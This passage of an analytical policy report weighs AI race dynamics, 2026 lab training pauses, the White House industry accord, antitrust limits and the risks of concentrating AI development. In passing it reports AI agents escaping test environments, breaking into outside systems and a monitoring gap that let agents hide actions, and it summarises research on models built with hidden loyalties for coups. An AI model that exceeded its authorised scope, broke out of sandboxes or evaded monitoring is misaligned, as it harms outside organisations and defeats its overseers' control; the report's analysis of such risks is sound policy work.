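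Hosting other countries' data centres could also give a country leverage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare this leverage to OPEC's over oil, and think that a country with even a few per cent of the world's AI computing could do real harm by taking it offline. The threat works only if the host is willing to lose the business, and customers would have good reason to move elsewhere after the first threat.

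The European Union's leverage comes from its market. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, against providers of general-purpose models, including American companies. It can demand information, evaluate a model and require the provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, have it withdrawn, or fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. On Anthropic's 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, the maximum fine would be about $138 million. Losing European customers would probably cost the company more, so the power to restrict a model is the stronger threat.

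These powers are only a few months old, and a contested investigation would normally take longer than that to end in a fine. The Commission can use them to keep a model out until the developer makes it safer, but it cannot force a developer to keep supplying one or the US government to keep allowing it. A lab that dislikes the conditions can release its model in Europe later or not at all.

Foreign customers as a group have some leverage over the labs, which earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and so have a strong reason to resist cut-offs. That leverage did not protect any of them on 12 June, when Anthropic wanted to keep its foreign customers but the government overruled it.

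### Buying chips and staying dependent

The main objection to sovereign AI programmes, which CNAS itself raises, is that they only move a country's dependence to another part of the supply chain. A country that builds a national data centre to avoid relying on American cloud companies still fills it with American chips.

If the United States cuts off supply, a country that rents a closed model loses all access on the first evening, while a country that runs its own American chips loses computing power gradually. Suppose each chip lasts four years and the country replaces a quarter of them each year. If the United States stops all sales, the country still has three-quarters of its computing power after one year and half after two. It can use that time to negotiate, find another supplier or wait for a new administration. An embargo as short as the June order would hardly affect it.

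This reply applies only to countries that can run the chips themselves. The Abu Dhabi cloud would still be vulnerable to an order against Oracle, no matter who owns the hardware. The country also needs a model good enough for the work. Some governments train their own from scratch, but about two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Smaller models can still be useful for narrow tasks. According to CNAS, the Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss-trained model, and the adapted version translates confidential documents better than Meta's Llama Scout.

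Even a modest programme competes with simpler ways to protect a country. Known AI-assisted attacks have mostly exploited unpatched software, default passwords and exposed services. Woodward and Rogoyski think that a poorer country almost certainly gets more protection today from fixing these weaknesses than from training a model. This is a much stronger argument against national training projects than against a small facility that keeps essential services running.

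Owning chips would not protect a country's access to AI if the seller could switch them off remotely. The Chip Security Act now before Congress would require chips to confirm their location, but not to include a way to disable them. If a later law required that, a country could lose the use of its own chips as quickly as it could lose access to a rented model.

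## Who can impose a safety limit

A developer that holds a model back for more testing, or stops training it, loses time that its competitors can use. Whether a safety limit lasts therefore depends partly on what competitors do. Researchers have modelled this problem as a race, and several labs faced it in 2026 when they paused some of their work.

### A race in which safety costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team values a rival's success at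 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε ÷ μ. Beating an equally careful rival instead of losing to it is worth s × e. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases the cut only adds risk, at a cost of ε ÷ n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

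s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

A high μ means that skill decides the race, so cutting corners gains little. The table applies the model's formulas to μ = 2 and gives the probability of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
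| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous in all three rows. A team that knows it is weak gambles on low safety to catch up. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader sets its safety at its lead over the second team divided by e, the highest level at which the second team would gain nothing by cutting its own safety to overtake. A leader with a narrow lead therefore takes almost no precautions.

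Adding teams also usually increases the risk. The exception is a race decided mostly by skill in which each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because a larger field makes the winner more likely to be a strong team that didn't need to take risks.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that safety always slows a lab down, that there is one winner, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that nobody outside the race can enforce a rule. The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster fits 2026 badly. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test, and three Anthropic models broke into other organisations' systems during testing, so a lab can do harm without winning. Safety also has commercial value, since businesses are reluctant to buy an agent that ignores its instructions.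 The information available to the labs is closest to the case in the last column of the table, because they can test each other's products on the day of release.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) drops the assumption that only the winning lab is dangerous. In its model, a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. Each lab decides how much of its compute to devote to making models more capable during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

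A racing lab accepts a month's delay only if the delay reduces the accumulated danger by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate. κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning the market, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. The first term contains N because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates. With three labs, r at 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and π at one half, the sum is about 8.3% a month. If one rule set the pace for all three, no lab would fall behind another, so they would accept a delay for as little as 0.25%.

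| Who slows down | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (three racing labs) | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab, to the pace of the common rule | Varies by lab | 57% |
| All three labs, under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

The restrained lab's two rivals slow down a little, cutting the share of their compute spent on research from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe is 53% with two labs in the race and 81% with four or five.

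Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ to make the labs race at the speed he had assumed, so none of these percentages is a forecast. When he starts from 25% instead, the common rule still lowers the risk a great deal, to 3.8%.

In a laboratory game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Volunteers in a game have much less at stake than the head of a lab, but the result suggests that a pause by the leader might calm a race, and that a lab already behind would find a pause harder to sustain.

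### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's August pause followed the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the "critical" level for hacking. On 18 August the company said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

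OpenAI used the time to isolate its test environments and extend its monitoring, which adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* says the delayed run was for Astra. This is doubtful, because OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the run restarted on 28 August, and Astra came out only six days later.

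The second pause was broader. In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the breach to 2 September, while the Press Trust of India had earlier reported 20 September. OpenAI had announced the pause by 25 September and resumed training on 1 October, so the pause lasted between about a week and a month. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that before restarting, OpenAI barred internet access for frontier training and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments.

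OpenAI also held back a finished product. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Anthropic wrote in its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The company itself made the decision in every case. The rivals' dates in the table come from 9to5Mac, AFP, Reuters and 9to5Google.

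| What stopped | For how long | What rivals did around that time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models for release | Two weeks in August | SpaceX released Grok 4.6 on 12 August |
| OpenAI's largest planned run | Until 28 August | As above |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training | Several weeks | OpenAI began to release Astra on 3 September |
| OpenAI's training of its most capable models | Until 1 October | Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
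| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date reported at the time | Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September |

Rivals kept releasing models, though they may have prepared them long before. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in mid-September that the industry did not need to slow down together, but also said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported.

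A pause can also be good publicity. *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026), from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, called the August announcement the latest fashion in showing off a model's abilities. OpenAI was indeed about to launch Astra. But it said the new security standards had caused significant costs and delays, and a company that only wanted attention would have had little reason to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra a month before its planned release.

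These pauses came in the same year that Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for dangerous capabilities, the company had committed to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

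Gan's model partly supports the change, since one lab's restraint reduces risk only about a quarter as much as a common rule would. But it still cuts the risk from 75% to 57%, which is a lot to give up. The new condition also releases Anthropic from pausing when the race is closest, which is when labs take the fewest precautions in the race model. Since Anthropic wrote both versions, nobody outside the company could have held it to the first, though its August pause shows that it may still stop when it chooses to.

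### What a pause costs the leader

In September Epoch AI put the two leading developers at 167 and 165 on its capabilities index. OpenAI's Astra had the higher score. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the lead was

(167 − 165) ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 1.7 months.

If OpenAI stopped improving while its nearest rival continued at the usual rate, the rival would catch up in about 1.7 months. A two-week pause would shrink OpenAI's lead by about half a point, or a little over a quarter. After a six-month pause, OpenAI would be five points behind, or 4.3 months of progress.

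Gan's formula can convert these delays into odds of winning the market. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08. Against two equal rivals, a lab with a lead of 1.7 months would have a 36% chance of winning. If it were 4.3 months behind, its chance would fall to 27%. The drop would be larger if buyers cared more about having the best model than Gan assumes.

The estimate of 1.7 months is very rough because the scores are imprecise. The range for the score of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model on the same index, was about 11 points wide, equivalent to more than nine months of progress. If the two leaders' scores are anywhere near that uncertain, it isn't clear who is ahead. The index also can't include unreleased models, and it averages over many skills, so a lab could lead comfortably in hacking, where a pause matters most, and trail in everything else.

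A real pause also delays a lab less than the calculation suggests, because its researchers can prepare the next run and new chips keep arriving. In Gan's model, a lab that halves its research share from 50% to 25% needs only 22.1 months instead of 18.

However, a short lead could matter much more later. In Gan's scenario, the first half of the capability gain takes 15 months and the second half takes only three, so near the end a 1.7-month lead would separate two very different models.

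All the American labs could pause together without losing ground to one another. But they would still have to watch the open-weight developers, who were four to seven months behind on most measures.

### Limits that bind more than one lab

The July break-ins prompted more than 1,000 technology employees to sign a petition, apparently the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". The Straits Times reports that the petition called on the US government to support a coordinated slowdown in the most advanced AI. After the August pause, Sam Altman said the whole field would have to agree on safety standards, but OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

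On 12 September Dario Amodei proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Developers would first let outside evaluators work inside their companies, then coordinate on the pace of progress, and finally seek cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to the first step and that Altman had promised OpenAI would do the same.

In an earlier pilot review, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had inside access at OpenAI. They reported in October that the company's internal systems had several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times. Evaluators who can inspect a system but not halt it have to rely on the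 company to act on their findings.

Amodei's second step has progressed less. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September, covers only controls and audits of model safety. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as staying with self-regulation. President Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

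The accord sets no penalties. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to announce by the end of the month a process for controls that keep models from entering digital systems in unexpected ways, CNA reported. That directly addresses the summer's failures. But much depends on the auditors, whom the companies hire. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Her own firm sells AI assurance services, so it could gain from stricter rules on who may do the audits.

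The accord also does not cover speed, so in Gan's model the race stays as fast as before, although better safety work could still make it less dangerous. If every lab used 25% of its compute for safety instead of 5%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. One reason it would not fall further is that the labs would also raise the share they use for research from 50% to 75%, taking compute away from customers. With a common limit on research and the same 25% for safety, the probability would fall to 4%.

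Unlike the accord, state laws can bind companies. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and registration begins in November 2026, according to WXXI News. Both laws rely mainly on disclosure. Companies write their own frameworks, which can be cautious or vague, and neither law controls the industry's pace of development. Congress could also override them.

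ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models so that Congress can use it when writing a federal law.

Amodei's third step requires an agreement with China. Axios reported that on 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. These arrangements could help each side tell an accident from an attack, but as announced, they do not limit anyone's AI training. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy and makes cooperation on safety research harder. It also warns that officials might come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed worse.

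Antitrust law is a further obstacle for American labs, because competitors who agree to slow down may break it. To a customer, a joint pause looks much like an agreement to withhold a better product. Gan points out that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some protection. Under Justice Department guidance, the "rule of reason" applies to qualifying joint ventures and work on standards, so a court weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. The law firm Crowell & Moring has warned that even the regular meetings planned under the accord may raise antitrust concerns.

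Safety standards are therefore easier to defend than a joint limit on research, and an agreement on prices or output would be the hardest to defend. A law that ordered every lab to slow down would avoid most of this problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another. It would also solve the problem of labs breaking their promises. In Gan's model, every lab would gain by secretly going faster than the common pace.

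### The case for fewer developers

The accord has six signatories, so 15 pairs of companies have to trust each other. With three signatories, there would be three pairs, inspectors would have fewer sites to visit and fewer staff to question, and a cheat would be easier to identify.

The small number of chip suppliers already makes a safety limit easier to impose. Belfield (2024) compares AI with nuclear technology in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Each of the sensitive goods that the main group of nuclear exporters controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. He suggests that governments could let a company accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if it accepts oversight. The company would have to report large training runs in advance, and might eventually need approval for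 each one.

Auditors could check for secret training runs by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to reply in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The check shows whether a chip is in use without revealing the code or data on it. Belfield's plan assumes that progress will keep requiring ever more compute. He acknowledges that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make the plan much less attractive.

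The objection is that fewer developers means more power for each. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group seize control of a country. Until now, anyone attempting a coup has needed soldiers, officials and technicians, who could stop it if enough of them refused to help. AI that does their work would remove this check. The leaders of a lab or a government might make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone, or secretly build that loyalty into a model that the army later adopts. They might also deny others access to the best systems for planning, hacking or designing weapons. The paper's proposed remedies include audits for hidden loyalties and giving several independent parties access to the strongest capabilities.

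Nobody has staged such a coup, and today's AI can't replace an army. The catastrophe in Gan's model hasn't happened either, so people who take that danger seriously can't dismiss a coup just because it lies in the future. The danger would be especially worrying if there were only one developer, because no outsider would have a comparable model to detect or resist what it was doing.

However, the race gets worse as more organisations set their own pace, whereas the danger of a coup grows when a few people can give orders to a powerful system without anyone else's consent. A common rule can slow five separate labs without putting their models under one command. Gan assumes in his main calculation that the danger under a common rule is the same for any number of labs, though more labs could well mean more accidents or thefts. Still, the case for merging labs is strongest where nobody can enforce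 a rule among them.

Enforcing a safety limit also gives the enforcer power, but not necessarily the power to use the models. An inspector who can only stop a training run might abuse that authority to favour one company, but could not use it to run a cyberattack or deploy large numbers of AI agents. Quick court review of each order would further reduce the risk of abuse. The June order against Anthropic was not subject to such a check before it took effect.

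Belfield also describes a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together in heavily guarded facilities. It would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot worked, absorb the remaining projects and then seek agreements with adversaries. He argues that it could be safer, more legitimate and less prone to misuse than development by technology companies or a single state. In the race model, merging teams reduces the number of competitors, and teams that share the result have less enmity.

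The order of those steps is a weakness because China would face a united American-led effort for years before the project offered it an agreement, and might respond by racing harder. Fewer teams would then be competing, but the two that remained would be more hostile to each other. A thief would also need to break into only one project to steal the world's best model, although a single project could afford better security.

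The danger of misuse is hard to remove too. If the United States led the project, no independent developer could insist on limits like the two that Anthropic defended against the Pentagon. Allied governments could insist on such limits instead if the founding agreement required their consent for certain uses and kept some of the chips under their control. The project would depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, so the Netherlands and Taiwan could demand these terms before joining. They would have less influence once the project had its chips, unless the agreement let them shut down the part they hosted.
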